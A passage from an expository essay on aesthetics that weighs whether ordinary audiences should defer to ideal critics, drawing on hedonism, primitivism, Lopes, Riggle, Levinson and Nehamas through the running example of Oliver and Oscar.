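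Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ordinary drinkers may get little from expert ratings because they don't like the same wines as experts. They also describe experiments by Weil, who gave people three glasses of wine, two from the same bottle, and asked which was different. One wine came from a vintage that the critic Robert Parker had rated between average and appalling, and the other from one he had rated excellent or better. People picked the odd glass 41 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Those who could tell the wines apart were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

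For these drinkers, choosing wine on Parker's advice would mostly have meant spending more. Whether they should learn to like what he liked depends on how trained tasters came to have their taste, which Goldstein and colleagues leave open. The tasters may have acquired it, or they may have been born with an unusual ability and taken a wine course because of it. If they were born with it, someone without the ability could take the same course and still not get the pleasure. The students who dropped out of the imaginary opera course may also have lacked the ability to enjoy what they were taught.

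### Do people know what they enjoy?

Researchers mostly have to ask people how much they enjoyed something. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, the painter Kevin Melchionne argues that people are often wrong about how much they enjoyed a work, what in it pleased them, or whether they liked it more than another. He isn't worried about simple cases, such as knowing that one is bored.

Part of the trouble is memory. In experiments with unpleasant noises and pain, people's overall ratings afterward depended mostly on the most intense moment and the last one, a bias known as the *peak/end effect*. Suppose Nora reads a serious novel for ten hours, enjoying the first nine at a level of 4 and the devastating last hour at a level of 10. Her average is 4.6, but she may well remember the book as a 9. A critic who praises long novels with great endings could be making the same mistake in perfectly good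 faith. (Or perhaps the remembered pleasure is the one that matters, since she will have it for much longer. A hedonist needs some view about this before doing the sum.)

Melchionne is more worried about what happens when people give reasons. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked people which jams they preferred, and asked some of them to explain why. Those who didn't explain had preferences that agreed with experts', while those who did changed their minds more often and moved away from the experts' opinions. In a related study, people chose an art poster to take home, and those who had analyzed their reasons were less likely to hang it up later.

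Melchionne thinks that people looking for a reason for their preference pick whatever comes to mind and then adjust the preference to fit it. A museum visitor who has learned that Cézanne is famous for his color may say that she loves the color in a portrait, when she has inferred this from what she learned. Over time, people can also shape their reports to suit the taste they would like to have.

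Critics give reasons for their responses as part of their job, so Melchionne's argument makes it harder to trust Oscar's report of how much he enjoys Mozart. But the people in these experiments presumably had little practice in explaining why they preferred a jam, whereas critics may have learned to describe a response without changing it. The jam study also gives Hume some support, because people who simply tasted and chose agreed with the experts without any training. He would expect roughly this result if people are fundamentally alike, though the results for wine suggest the opposite.

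Ordinary listeners can also misjudge their own enjoyment. Oliver could be wrong about how much he enjoys Radiohead, especially if he has spent years telling people why the band is good.

Melchionne notes that psychologists trust a report more when it matches what the person later does. Oliver could apply this to Oscar by finding out what he listens to at home when he isn't working. If it is usually *The Marriage of Figaro*, Oscar probably does enjoy Mozart. If he rarely listens to Mozart, Oliver has some reason to doubt it. But the argument from pleasure depends on comparing how much Oscar enjoys the opera with how much Oliver enjoys Radiohead, and this test can't make that comparison.

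### Learning to love bad novels

Even if better evidence showed that ideal critics enjoy art more than anyone else, we could still ask whether their way of getting pleasure is the one to copy. No experiment could fix this problem with the argument from pleasure.

The problem comes from the hedonists' requirement that a work be properly experienced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Monroe Beardsley began with a simpler version of hedonism that left this requirement out. That version allows for undervaluing a work, since a reader can get less pleasure from a novel than it can give. But it rules out *overvaluation*, which means getting more pleasure from a work than a correct understanding of it would give. If Nora gets 10 units of pleasure from a novel, then the novel can give 10 units, so on this version she can't be enjoying it too much.

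Yet people do overvalue books. The detective in a clumsy thriller might have blue eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another because the author forgot their color. A reader who takes the change as a subtle hint about the detective's divided nature may be thrilled by it. Beardsley therefore added that the gratification counts only when a person has "correctly and completely experienced" the work. The thriller's real value then depends on how much pleasure it gives to people who recognize the mistake.

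James Shelley argues that hedonists can't explain why anyone should care about valuing artworks correctly. They can explain what is wrong with undervaluing a good novel, because the reader misses out on pleasure. But a reader who overvalues a poor novel gets extra pleasure, so hedonists can't explain what is wrong with her mistake. Shelley says they have one mechanism to explain value and another to explain mistakes about value, and "if one is functioning, the other is not."

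Suppose Nora could take a different two-year course, during which she would also get 5 units of pleasure from each novel, that taught her to misread poor novels so inventively that she got 10 units from each. She would then get 200 units a year, 40 more than before the course, and would make up the pleasure she lost during it in three years instead of six. If pleasure is what counts, she should choose this course over the one that teaches her to appreciate serious fiction. By the same reasoning, ideal critics should consider taking it too, because they never overvalue anything and so miss a great deal of pleasure.

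Something like this is possible in practice. Goldstein and colleagues describe a study in which Hilke Plassmann and others gave people the same wine more than once with different prices attached. People reported more pleasure when they believed the wine was expensive, and brain scans showed the same pattern. It seems, then, that a hedonist who wants more pleasure from a $10 wine should ask a friend to tell her falsely that it cost more.

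In other cases it is hard to say which experience is correct. In another experiment they describe, people tried beer with vinegar in it. Those who learned about the vinegar before drinking liked the beer less than those who learned after drinking but before rating it. Perhaps the drinkers who didn't know overvalued bad beer, or perhaps the vinegar was fine and those who knew were prejudiced against it. Hume's traits don't settle the matter, since he wanted judges both to notice every ingredient and to set prejudice aside.

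A hedonist could accept Shelley's conclusion but deny that it is a problem for hedonism. On this view, Beardsley's requirement determines how good a novel is, but not how anyone ought to read it, so the inventive misreader does nothing wrong by enjoying a bad book. This position is consistent, but it would be awkward for Levinson, because a work's value would no longer guide what people have most reason to do. Oliver, for example, could agree that Mozart is better than Celine Dion and still ask to be taught to overvalue Celine Dion.

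### Pleasure over a whole life

In *Building a Better Aesthetic Hedonism*, Nguyen and Strohl (2024) reply to Shelley by considering the pleasure in a person's whole aesthetic life instead of in single encounters with works. They argue that a hedonist then has good reasons to care about evaluating works correctly, even when doing so gives her less pleasure in the short run.

A reader has several reasons to care what a book is really like. Knowing this helps her choose the next one and talk about books with other people, who will soon notice if she has been reading things into them. The interpreting and arguing that Nguyen values also go better when everyone is discussing the book the author wrote.

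The enjoyment of made-up merits may also fade. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, and a trick for enjoying bad novels might also work less well over time. Suppose Nora reads 20 novels a year. After her course in misreading, she gets 10 units of enjoyment from each poor novel in the first year and half a unit less each year after that. Over ten years, she gets 1,550 units. If she had learned to appreciate serious novels and kept getting 9 units from each, she would have had 1,800.

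So the reply works well if overvaluation usually fades or leads to trouble, but nothing guarantees that it does. Some people join a fan club, share the same generous misreadings with hundreds of friends, and still delight in the books at seventy. Shelley could cite such a fan, and a hedonist who counts pleasure over a whole life would have to say that the fan was right to overvalue the books. Similarly, a shopkeeper who is honest only because cheating loses customers has no reason to be honest with a tourist who will never come back.

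This is a serious weakness if we want to know whether hedonism is true, since Shelley thinks something is wrong with overvaluation even when it brings more pleasure. Philosophers who agree with him usually conclude that pleasure isn't the good people seek in art. But Oliver only needs advice that will probably serve him well, and someone who understands what he reads and hears will plausibly do better over forty years than someone who doesn't.

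Even so, this gives Oliver less reason to follow Oscar than it might seem. Nguyen and Strohl give him a reason to evaluate works correctly, and Oscar can help by pointing out what he has missed, but Oliver can accept that help without coming to prefer what Oscar prefers. A reader might understand exactly how a good thriller works, see that it is a lesser book than *Middlemarch*, and still enjoy it more. She isn't overvaluing it, because her pleasure doesn't depend on a mistake. Lifetime pleasure gives her a reason to change only if understanding both books correctly would eventually make her enjoy *Middlemarch* more.

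### Pleasures that come to people who aren't looking for them

Suppose Nora chooses the course in serious fiction because she expects it to bring her more pleasure. Dominic Lopes, another critic of hedonism, thinks such a motive can prevent the pleasure. His example is a visitor to the Louvre who comes across some paintings by Chardin, the eighteenth-century French painter of quiet domestic scenes. She gets the pleasure they offer, but only as long as she looks at them without seeking it.

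Van der Berg gives the example of a drummer in a drum circle on a beach in Vancouver. The drummer concentrates on keeping time with the group, gets into a groove and feels a rush of pleasure. When he turns his attention to the pleasure to savor it, he loses the rhythm and then the pleasure. He could have the pleasure only as a by-product of trying to do something else.

Lopes claims this only about *some* aesthetic pleasures. Plenty of people put on a favorite song just to enjoy it, and they do enjoy it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the point may apply to novels. Perhaps people who read for pleasure get it from *The Da Vinci Code* but not from *Middlemarch*, which gives pleasure to people who read it for some other reason. That would help explain why most people seem to prefer *The Da Vinci Code*. It would also mean that promising Nora more pleasure is a poor way to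 get her to enjoy George Eliot.

The argument is against hedonism as a theory of reasons. Part of the theory's appeal is its seemingly easy explanation that people seek out beautiful things because they want the pleasure. But in cases like the drummer's, something other than the desire for pleasure has to motivate the person when he acts well. Van der Berg says that hedonists can accept this, but that their view then loses some of its appeal.

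The argument from pleasure still works as practical advice. People can't fall asleep by trying hard to, but they can go to bed early because they want to sleep. Similarly, wanting pleasure can be a good reason to visit the Louvre or enroll in a course, as long as a person stops thinking about pleasure once she is there. Hume's advice to cultivate a delicate taste for the sake of happiness could work the same way.

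However, if Nora stops after each chapter to work out whether she has reached 5 units of enjoyment, she may never reach 9. She should be thinking about Dorothea Brooke, so it is difficult for her to check halfway through whether the training is working.

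## Is a work's being better a reason in itself to prefer it?

If someone asks Nora why she is reading *Middlemarch*, she may well say that it is a great novel, without mentioning what it will do for her. Some philosophers think this answer is complete and doesn't rely on an implied promise of pleasure. If they are right, Oscar's case to Oliver is much simpler, since he can just say that Mozart is better.

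### Two questions about aesthetic value

Philosophers now usually split the question "What is aesthetic value?" in two. They ask what makes the value *aesthetic*, as opposed to moral or financial, and what makes it a *value*, something that gives people reasons. Someone who doesn't collect stamps can understand that rarity and condition make a stamp valuable to collectors and still see no reason to want it.

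According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a value is aesthetic when things have it because of how they look, sound, taste, smell or feel. That suits paintings better than novels, since nobody sees or hears the beauty of a plot. The philosopher Frank Sibley wrote that people have to *feel* the power of a novel, which suggests that a value may instead be aesthetic because people perceive it directly rather than work it out, whatever it depends on.

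Oliver could accept either view and still want to know why aesthetic value should matter to him. Hedonists can easily reply that good works give pleasure.

### *Middlemarch* and *The Da Vinci Code*

In *Good-for-nothings*, Susan Wolf (2010) argues against the view that nothing can be good unless it is good *for* someone. If a novel's value came from what it does for readers, she says, Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* would seem to be better than *Middlemarch*, because people read it more avidly and recommend it more to their friends. She takes *Middlemarch* to be the better book.

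A hedonist will say that only well-informed readers count, and that they enjoy *Middlemarch* more. Wolf doubts that they must. But suppose they do, and ask why. Presumably they enjoy its complex structure, the quality of its prose, its subtle characters and its insight into society. These are the things that make it a good novel, so it looks as if informed readers enjoy *Middlemarch* because it is good. The hedonist needs it to be good because they enjoy it. (The puzzle is a version of one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.)

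The hedonist can reply that structure and good prose are just what causes pleasure in readers who can detect them. Butter likewise helps explain why people enjoy a cake, but nobody thinks they are admiring some excellence the butter would have even if no one enjoyed it.

This is consistent, but it doesn't describe every experience well. Van der Berg quotes the philosopher David Davies on a Turner painting that Davies had come to understand. Davies says that if his experience of it changed, that was because he had become aware of a value the picture has. A second problem is that readers distinguish novels by their depth, subtlety, complexity and insight, and a hedonist has to find a matching difference in the value of the reading experience without mentioning the book's merits.

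Ben Bramble, in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, defends pleasure against Wolf. He notes that advertising and friends' enthusiasm can make people want a book that gives them little pleasure, so avid reading is poor evidence of enjoyment. He thinks great novels offer more pleasure to those who understand them, because they are better at immersing readers in another world, acquainting them with the characters and making them think. The pleasures of thrillers are easier to notice because they come with gasps and sweaty palms. The pleasures of *Middlemarch* may be more like having a sense of smell. Bramble mentions a man who had never thought about his until he lost it and found his whole world poorer.

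Bramble may be right, but pleasures that readers barely notice are difficult to count, and Oscar could hardly offer his own report of them as evidence. Someone could also agree that informed readers get more pleasure from *Middlemarch* and still think they get it because the book is good.

The order of explanation matters to Oliver. If Oscar and his peers enjoy Mozart's operas because the operas are good, they are detecting value rather than creating it, so Enoch's complaint about idealizing loses its force.

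### Works that merit the pleasure they give

*Aesthetic primitivism* is the view that aesthetic value is basic, so that neither pleasure nor any other value explains it. Its defenders include James Shelley, Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus. It is also called the Auburn view because many of its defenders teach at Auburn University.

Primitivists describe the structure of aesthetic value using the idea of *merit*, without trying to define that value in simpler terms. A thing merits a response when that is the right response to have toward it. Oedipus, for example, merits pity even from an audience that feels none. Primitivists hold that a beautiful work merits an experience in which a person is aware of the work as meriting that very experience. Gorodeisky and Marcus think the experience is a kind of pleasure, while Shelley thinks it is a kind of perception.

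The description is circular, but the experience is familiar. Gorodeisky and Marcus, in *Aesthetic Rationality*, contrast two ways of liking Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*. One viewer likes it because Cary Grant reminds him of a favorite schoolteacher. That explains why he likes the film but gives nobody else a reason to like it. Another viewer likes it for the acting and direction, and in enjoying them she feels that the film deserves to be enjoyed. She would think someone who sat through it unmoved had missed something.

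So primitivists can accept that good works please people, but they deny that this is what makes the works good. Gorodeisky (2019), in *On Liking Aesthetic Value*, finds support for this in how people recommend things. She imagines a friend, Abigail, who takes her advice and spends two months reading Elena Ferrante's Neapolitan novels, then confesses that she believes they are excellent but doesn't like them. Gorodeisky would be disappointed, even though Abigail's belief is true, because Abigail would have missed the novels' beauty.

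This gives a short answer to Levinson's question. Ideal critics are people who respond to works as the works deserve. If *Don Giovanni* merits more delight than Oliver takes in it, he is missing something that Oscar isn't. Izeal critics may agree with each other perfectly, but their favorites merit the delight they take in them only by luck. The same idea explains what is wrong with overvaluing a clumsy thriller, since the reader enjoys it more than it merits.

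### Does this explain anything?

Levinson asked why Oliver should prefer what ideal critics prefer. The answer that it deserves to be preferred may explain too little. It resembles the explanation a doctor gives in one of Molière's comedies, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep.

Gorodeisky thinks we can say a lot about why any *particular* work is good. Henry James's *The Ambassadors* is excellent because of its fine sentences and intricate characters. A temple garden in Kamakura, Japan, is beautiful because of its hydrangeas, rocks, steps and bridges, and how well they go together. But she thinks asking in general why beautiful things are good makes as little sense as asking why virtuous people are good. She also admits that her account is circular in a way, since she describes the value by the pleasure it merits and that pleasure partly by the value. She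 considers this harmless because it shows how the value and the pleasure are connected.

Wolf is less comfortable. She asks what is so good about beauty if it doesn't benefit us, calls this a good and difficult question, and regrets having no satisfactory answer. She thinks philosophers who insist that beautiful things just *are* good are getting rid of the problem by decree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the arguments for primitivism so far as "far from decisive."

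Still, every account of reasons stops somewhere. A hedonist who says that Mozart gives pleasure won't have much to add if asked what is good about pleasure. The hedonist has an advantage, though, because Oliver already wants pleasure and so is unlikely to ask.

But Oliver probably cares about merit too. Critics of hedonism imagine a drug that gives a person exactly the experience of a great work. On a hedonist view, the drug would seem to be just as good as the work, though hedonists mostly reply that nothing could give someone that experience without the work itself. If Oliver would feel cheated by a drug that gave him the experience of hearing Radiohead, he wants the music as well as the feeling. When he complains about Celine Dion, he presumably means that her songs don't deserve their success, not just that they fail to please him. If he appeals to merit there, he can't easily dismiss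 it when Oscar brings up Mozart.

Primitivism has a more serious gap. It explains why ideal critics would be worth listening to, but it provides no way of telling which critics are responding correctly. An izeal critic also feels that her favorites deserve the pleasure she takes in them, and as far as she can tell, her feeling is just like Oscar's. To choose between them, Oliver needs the sort of evidence that other answers rely on, such as how Oscar responds to works that many cultures have admired, or whether Oscar can point out things in the music that Oliver then hears for himself.

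### Boring films that one believes are great

Gorodeisky and Marcus distinguish an aesthetic judgment, which they take to be a feeling of appreciation, from a belief about a work's value. Like Robson, they think testimony can provide only the belief.

Gorodeisky and Marcus discuss a game in which people list the ten best films of the year. They would disqualify the list of a player who found *Timbuktu* boring but included it because the critic Manohla Dargis says it is great. This player has recorded Dargis's judgment in place of her own, whereas someone who sincerely includes a terrible film has at least made the right kind of list. But they see nothing wrong with her leaving *Timbuktu* off and adding that it must be a great film, since Dargis says so.

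For Gorodeisky and Marcus, Dargis's opinion still counts after the player has seen the film, because it conflicts with her boredom and gives her reason to doubt that reaction. She might watch the film again, looking for what Dargis liked. Hopkins, by contrast, holds that a friend's opinion should count for nothing once you have seen the film yourself.

Primitivism therefore supports believing good critics, choosing what to see on their advice, and trying again to learn to like works one did not enjoy. How much effort to put into trying again is a separate question.

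### Fitting responses and worthwhile efforts

Suppose someone tells a very funny joke in Finnish. Laughter is the fitting response, and a person who doesn't know Finnish misses out on it. That doesn't mean she should spend three years learning the language.

Gorodeisky (2021) argues in *Must Reasons Be Either Theoretical or Practical?* that a reason for doing something usually concerns the point of doing it, whereas a reason for appreciating a novel concerns the novel. For example, the fact that reading Ferrante's novels will make you a connoisseur of Italian literature doesn't explain why they are good. People also can't appreciate a novel at will, as they can decide to buy one. Gorodeisky grants that the time and effort needed to become able to appreciate *The Tale of Genji*, written in eleventh-century court Japanese, may outweigh a critic's reasons for appreciating it.

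The two kinds of reason are still connected. Gorodeisky argues that acting for the sake of a work's aesthetic value, for example by translating a novel or restoring a painting, makes sense only if the work merits pleasure. So if Mozart's music didn't merit delight, spending a year learning to delight in it would be a mistake on aesthetic grounds. But the fact that it does merit delight isn't enough to show that Oliver should spend the year.

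Wolf thinks a life goes better if it includes being "in appreciative touch" with some of the most valuable things in the world. On this view, learning to appreciate Mozart could be good for Oliver even if it brought him no more pleasure than he has now.

However, Wolf also says there is more great art than anyone has time for. She admires the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Gerrit Dou, but thinks that if he had become a chemist, people would have found other paintings just as rewarding, and perhaps nobody would have been worse off. If people could have managed without Dou, Oliver can probably manage without Mozart, since he already has Proust and Morandi.

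Bramble disagrees that artists are so replaceable. He loves Joanna Newsom's music and doubts that anything else the radio might have played would have appealed to him nearly as much. But he is describing a special connection between one musician and one listener. Oliver may have that connection with Radiohead and never find it with Mozart, however good Mozart is.

### Invitations and demands

Suppose there are 10,000 excellent novels in the world. If Nora reads 20 of them a year for 60 years, she will read 1,200 and miss the other 8,800, each of which merits a response. If merit demanded a response from everyone, she would be at fault for every novel she missed, and even the most diligent ideal critic would do little better. It seems more sensible to say that a work's merit *invites* people to appreciate it, so that they have a reason to read it but don't need an excuse if they don't.

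Immanuel Kant seems to disagree. In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he holds that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree, while someone who says she likes a certain wine speaks only for herself. But this demand applies only to people who judge the thing, and doesn't require anyone to seek it out. Gorodeisky and Marcus, whose view draws on Kant's, similarly say that a film's merits are reasons for everyone to enjoy it "when appropriately engaging with it."

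So Oliver does nothing wrong by skipping the opera, but if he goes and listens properly, Oscar may expect him to be delighted. Oliver can't meet that expectation by deferring. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant says that if someone reads him a poem he doesn't like and cites famous critics to prove that it is beautiful, he will stop his ears. Kant wants everyone to agree about beauty, but he wants each person's agreement to come from having felt it.

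A work's being better is a reason to like it more, but it is a reason to choose it only when combined with facts about the person choosing. A listener who delights in *Don Giovanni* as much as it merits might still play Radiohead more often. How much he should delight in each depends on the music, but which he should play this evening also depends on his mood, his company and the three hours the opera takes.

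### Doing well in a practice

Primitivists and hedonists both focus on what happens when someone appreciates a work. Dominic Lopes thinks this is too narrow. People also hang posters, lay out gardens, choose books for a book club, match wines to dishes and decide which old video games to preserve, and aesthetic value gives them reasons in all these activities. In *Being for Beauty* (2018), he presents a *network theory* meant to cover them all without treating appreciation as central.

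Lopes starts from the idea that anyone who does something has reason to do it well. In his words, "agents must use what they have to perform successfully." What counts as doing well depends on a person's role in a particular social practice. Suppose Oliver volunteers to plan a series of chamber concerts. He now has a reason to include a light Mozart quartet because it would balance a grim one by Shostakovich, even if he is still lukewarm about Mozart.

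His best adviser would be someone who has planned a lot of concerts, and she needn't be an ideal critic. Van der Berg explains that Lopes objects to the hedonists' description of Hume's true judges because real expertise is specialized by kind of art and activity, and depends on other people's expertise. Someone who restores old films knows different things from someone who reviews new ones, and neither may be much help with a garden. If Lopes is right, no single Oscar could improve Oliver's taste in everything.

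The network theory supports deferring to specialists mainly about what to *choose* or do, and about what to *believe* when the belief affects how well one acts. It gives much less support to *learning to like* what they like, except where the job requires it. A wine buyer, for example, probably can't do well without coming to enjoy some wines that puzzled her at first.

But Lopes's theory offers little guidance to someone outside a practice. Before Oliver volunteered, he had no concerts to plan well, and Lopes's principle doesn't help him decide whether to volunteer. The theory doesn't exclude izeal critics either. If they ran a reading circle with its own skills and standards, its members would have reason to defer to the best readers in it. Lopes could accept this, since he isn't trying to defend ideal critics, but then his theory mostly replaces Levinson's question instead of answering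 it.

Gorodeisky's point about action raises another doubt. A skilled restorer can do a superb job on a worthless picture. If saving a painting for its beauty makes sense only when the painting merits pleasure, the restorer's reason for saving it can't come entirely from doing the job well.

### A community of individuals

Riggle, who invented Oliver and Oscar, looks for the reason in what people do together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks other theories focus too much on one person alone with one work. He asks why people value things aesthetically at all, and why they do it in company. Inspired by the German poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, he answers that the practice exists to promote *aesthetic community*, in which people exercise a special kind of freedom and support each other in developing their individuality. On this view, called *aesthetic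 communitarianism*, a thing has aesthetic value to the extent that engaging with it promotes such a community.

This gives Oliver a reason to pay attention to other people's taste but not to replace his own with theirs. If six friends in a record club took turns choosing the music and all adopted Oscar's taste, they would have little left to show each other. The club goes better if each member listens seriously to what the others love, *chooses* some records on their advice and sometimes *learns to like* one. Oliver has reason to listen mainly to the people he shares his aesthetic life with. Oscar could be one of them, but as a fellow member with good records, who has as much reason to try Radiohead as Oliver has to try Mozart. The members could *believe* Oscar about which records are worth the club's attention, but his enjoying a record wouldn't settle how good it is.

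Wolf's two novels are awkward for Riggle, because *The Da Vinci Code* surely started more conversations in its day than *Middlemarch* did. Riggle could reply that the members of an aesthetic community must also become more fully individual through their conversations, and that George Eliot does more to help them do so than Dan Brown. But a primitivist will then ask why she helps more, and may suspect that it is because she wrote the better book.

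Paul Guyer finds a simpler social reason in Hume. On his reading, people want a standard of taste because they want to share their pleasures with others, and agreement makes sharing easier. Hume certainly thought that pleasures fade when people have no one to share them with.

Riggle's community depends on its members' differences, but a desire to share pleasures pushes people toward liking the same things. This desire gives them a reason to *learn to like* what others like, since Oliver can't share Oscar's delight in an opera merely by believing that the opera is good or by sitting next to him. But it doesn't determine whose taste Oliver should learn. If he moved to a town full of izeal critics, he would have a reason to acquire their taste, much as moving to Britain gives a driver a reason to keep to the left.

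Masterworks have some advantage here, because a person who loves Homer can share that pleasure with strangers in many countries. Ideal critics could help Oliver acquire that pleasure. But Hume thought true judges were rare, and he expected a delicate taste to make a person content with only a few companions. Someone who mainly wanted to share as many pleasures as possible might do better to learn to like *The Da Vinci Code*.

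## What would a person lose by coming to share ideal critics' taste?

Suppose Oliver does what Oscar asks, and after some years he enjoys everything Oscar enjoys, to the same degree and for the same reasons. He has gained whatever Mozart has to offer, and he always has company at the opera. But every other ideal critic has the same favorites, so people can no longer learn much about Oliver from his taste.

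Levinson (2010) raised this worry about his own view in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*. He accepts both that some artworks are demonstrably better than others and that personal taste matters, and he finds a tension between the two. As Riggle explains, Levinson thinks a person's preferences in art reveal who that person is and also partly *constitute* it. He calls the whole set of these preferences an *aesthetic personality*. Ideal critics all prefer better works to worse ones, so they have the same preferences, and the closer Oliver gets to being one of them, the less distinct his aesthetic personality becomes. In *Aesthetic Pursuits*, a review of the book that includes Levinson's paper, Matravers (2017) calls this "the paradox of aesthetic perfectionism" and thinks Levinson resolves it.

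The worry remains even if Oliver is sure that Oscar's taste is better, because he could still be unwilling to accept this loss to acquire it.

### A world with one taste

In *A Promise of Happiness*, Nehamas (2001) calls a world where everyone likes the same things "desolate, desperate," even if those things are good. He says, with some discomfort, that a world in which everyone loved Shakespeare, Titian and Bach for the same reasons seems to him no better than one in which everyone watched *Baywatch*. He shivers even at the thought of two people with identical judgments.

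He is arguing against followers of Kant, who hold that a true judgment of beauty binds everyone. He thinks this view has bad consequences in both the actual world and an ideal one. In the actual world, Kant's followers must regard anyone who disagrees with them as slightly defective, and since tastes differ everywhere, everybody will find everybody else defective. In an ideal world nobody would be defective, but only because they would all agree.

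The first half of this seems exaggerated. Nora can think a friend can't appreciate George Eliot's humor without feeling contempt for the friend, and she may suspect she is just as unable to appreciate jazz.

Nehamas has a better explanation of why agreement would be so bad. He thinks taste is a consistent sensibility that is part of a person's character and sets them apart even from close friends. If you let Martha Stewart or the critic Clement Greenberg choose your preferences, you may end up with good ones, but the taste "is no longer yours, but theirs."

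Nehamas (2000) still sees taste as social. In *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, he says that to find a novel beautiful is to imagine a community around it that one wants to join, though never a community of everyone. In an interview with the philosopher Jonny Thakkar, he compares such groups to the cults of ancient Greece. A devotee of Artemis could get along with a devotee of Aphrodite, whereas Christian churches tend to call each other heretics.

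The world Nehamas dreads would come from a great many people taking the same advice, not from Oliver's conversion alone. True judges are rare, and one more would leave the world about as varied as before. Nehamas's worry therefore counts more against recommending Oscar's taste to everybody than against Oliver's acquiring it.

### Levinson's three replies

Levinson makes three suggestions about how ideal critics could still have distinct aesthetic personalities. Riggle objects to each of them in a short 2013 response. Suppose Oscar has a colleague, Iris, who is also an ideal critic.

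The first suggestion is that critics have different histories. Perhaps Oscar came to Mozart from brass bands and Iris from punk. Levinson says that someone who now prefers only the best is still "inalterably" the person who once preferred lesser works. Riggle answers that this makes Oscar and Iris different people but doesn't give them different aesthetic personalities. Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and someone's history helps to cause those preferences but isn't one of them.

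Levinson puts more weight on the *choices* that critics can make among works they consider equally good, which seem to leave plenty of room for individual differences. If Oscar and Iris agree that twenty string quartets are equally great, there are 15,504 ways for each of them to pick five favorites. Riggle asks whether such favorites belong to an aesthetic personality. If Oscar's preference for a quartet helped to determine how good it is, Iris would presumably share it. If he prefers it because it reminds him of a friend, the preference isn't really aesthetic. And if he is merely in the mood for a Warhol today while Iris would rather look at a Motherwell, they may only seem to have different aesthetic personalities.

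This overlooks preferences that are about the music but don't imply that one work is better than another. Two quartets can be equally good, one for its wit and the other for its grief, and Oscar may be drawn to wit. Levinson can therefore keep this reply if he gives up the idea that ideal critics share *all* their aesthetic preferences. The reply still doesn't help Oliver much, because if good judges rank Radiohead below Mozart, he can choose freely among Mozart's quartets but can't keep Radiohead as his favorite.

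Levinson finally suggests that critics experience the works they all prefer differently, because they bring different memories to them. Riggle points out that an experience isn't a preference either. Even if Levinson widened his definition to include experiences, critics who agreed about so many works in so many art forms would probably have similar experiences of them, since their experiences give them reasons for their preferences. If the experiences did differ while the preferences matched perfectly, the difference would never show, and Riggle thinks that much of the value of being distinctive lies in expressing it to other people.

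But people show their taste in more than how they rank works. Suppose Oscar and Iris both put *King Lear* first among tragedies, Oscar because he has ungrateful children and Iris because she had an impossible father. Their different reasons would show as soon as they talked about the play. This is good reason to think that Levinson defined aesthetic personality too narrowly, and that critics with identical rankings could be less alike than he feared.

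### Does it matter if someone else has the same taste?

Riggle also doubts that the paradox needs solving. Perhaps the ideal for belief is to believe only what is true. A patient might still recover faster if she falsely believed her recovery was certain. That would give her a practical reason to depart from the ideal, but it wouldn't show that false beliefs are good *as beliefs*. Similarly, people might have reasons unrelated to beauty for wanting a unique taste, but these wouldn't show that ideal critics are a bad model for aesthetic life.

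In his 2015 paper, Riggle tests this with an example in which two people share a taste that nobody else has. One of them decides to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas. The other could make her taste unique by choosing Brahms instead, but this seems a poor reason to choose Brahms. Riggle adds that, for all he knows, every city contains someone with nearly his sensibility, and he doesn't mind. People are usually delighted to meet someone who loves the same things.

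He therefore asks what is wrong with Nehamas's uniform world. In a "poser world," everyone acts as if they love the same things but only some people do, which would be bad. In a "loving world," everyone really does love the same things, so every room would be in Riggle's style and he would enjoy every song. He suspects that the world Nehamas considers a nightmare would actually be pleasant.

Nehamas's remark about Martha Stewart fits the poser world better than the loving one, because it is a complaint about borrowing a taste, and people can share a taste without borrowing it. Nehamas says that an interpretation of a painting becomes yours only once you have worked it out in front of the painting. If Oliver came to love Mozart in that way, his love would be his own even if a million other people felt the same. Even so, nobody in the loving world could talk a friend into hearing what was good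 about a song the friend had dismissed, and Riggle's ideal of aesthetic community depends on people having different things to show each other.

### What Oliver is afraid of losing

If Oliver isn't worried about being unique, he must be worried about something else. Riggle thinks he fears losing his attachments to particular works.

Levinson's definition of aesthetic personality hides this because it includes every preference a person has. On that definition, Oliver's aesthetic personality changes whenever he stops liking a shirt or gets bored with a band he loved for one summer. He loses nothing in most of these changes. Riggle has long admired Shakespeare, but says he wouldn't be much bothered if he woke up one day admiring him less. He would be bothered if the same thing happened with Radiohead, Proust or Schubert.

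Riggle calls this kind of attachment *aesthetic love*, and distinguishes it from enjoying something a great deal. It can arise when a work expresses what a person would like to be. Someone who wants to live with frenetic creative energy may feel that he is living up to that ideal a little while he listens to Radiohead. It can also arise from a feeling of connection with the artist that resembles friendship. Riggle argues that a person who could not form such attachments would have a defective sensibility, however much she noticed in a work.

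A person can suffer one of the losses that Levinson and Riggle describe without the other. If Oliver already belongs to a large flock of what Riggle calls "Radiohead-Morandi-Proust sheep," he has no uniqueness to lose by following Oscar, but he could still lose the works he loves.

Loving one beautiful thing can also make a person less interested in others. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal in 1914 that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy the Italians their skies. In Proust's novel, the young Marcel weeps over the hawthorns he must leave and promises to visit them every spring instead of paying calls in Paris, though he soon breaks the promise. Riggle considers such absorption an ordinary part of responding to beauty. If the aim of aesthetic life were access to all the beauty in the world, Burchfield's love for his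 own sky would be a distraction from it, so Riggle doubts that this is the aim.

Loving a work of art can widen a person's interests. Nehamas fell in love with Manet's *Olympia*, a painting of a naked woman on a bed who looks out toward the viewer. To understand it, he studied nudes by Titian, Goya and Ingres. He also noticed that Manet seemed to be playing with François Boucher's portrait of his wife, who lies fully dressed in nearly the same pose, with a slipper dangling from her foot. He says that his attraction to the painting changed his life and brought him new friends.

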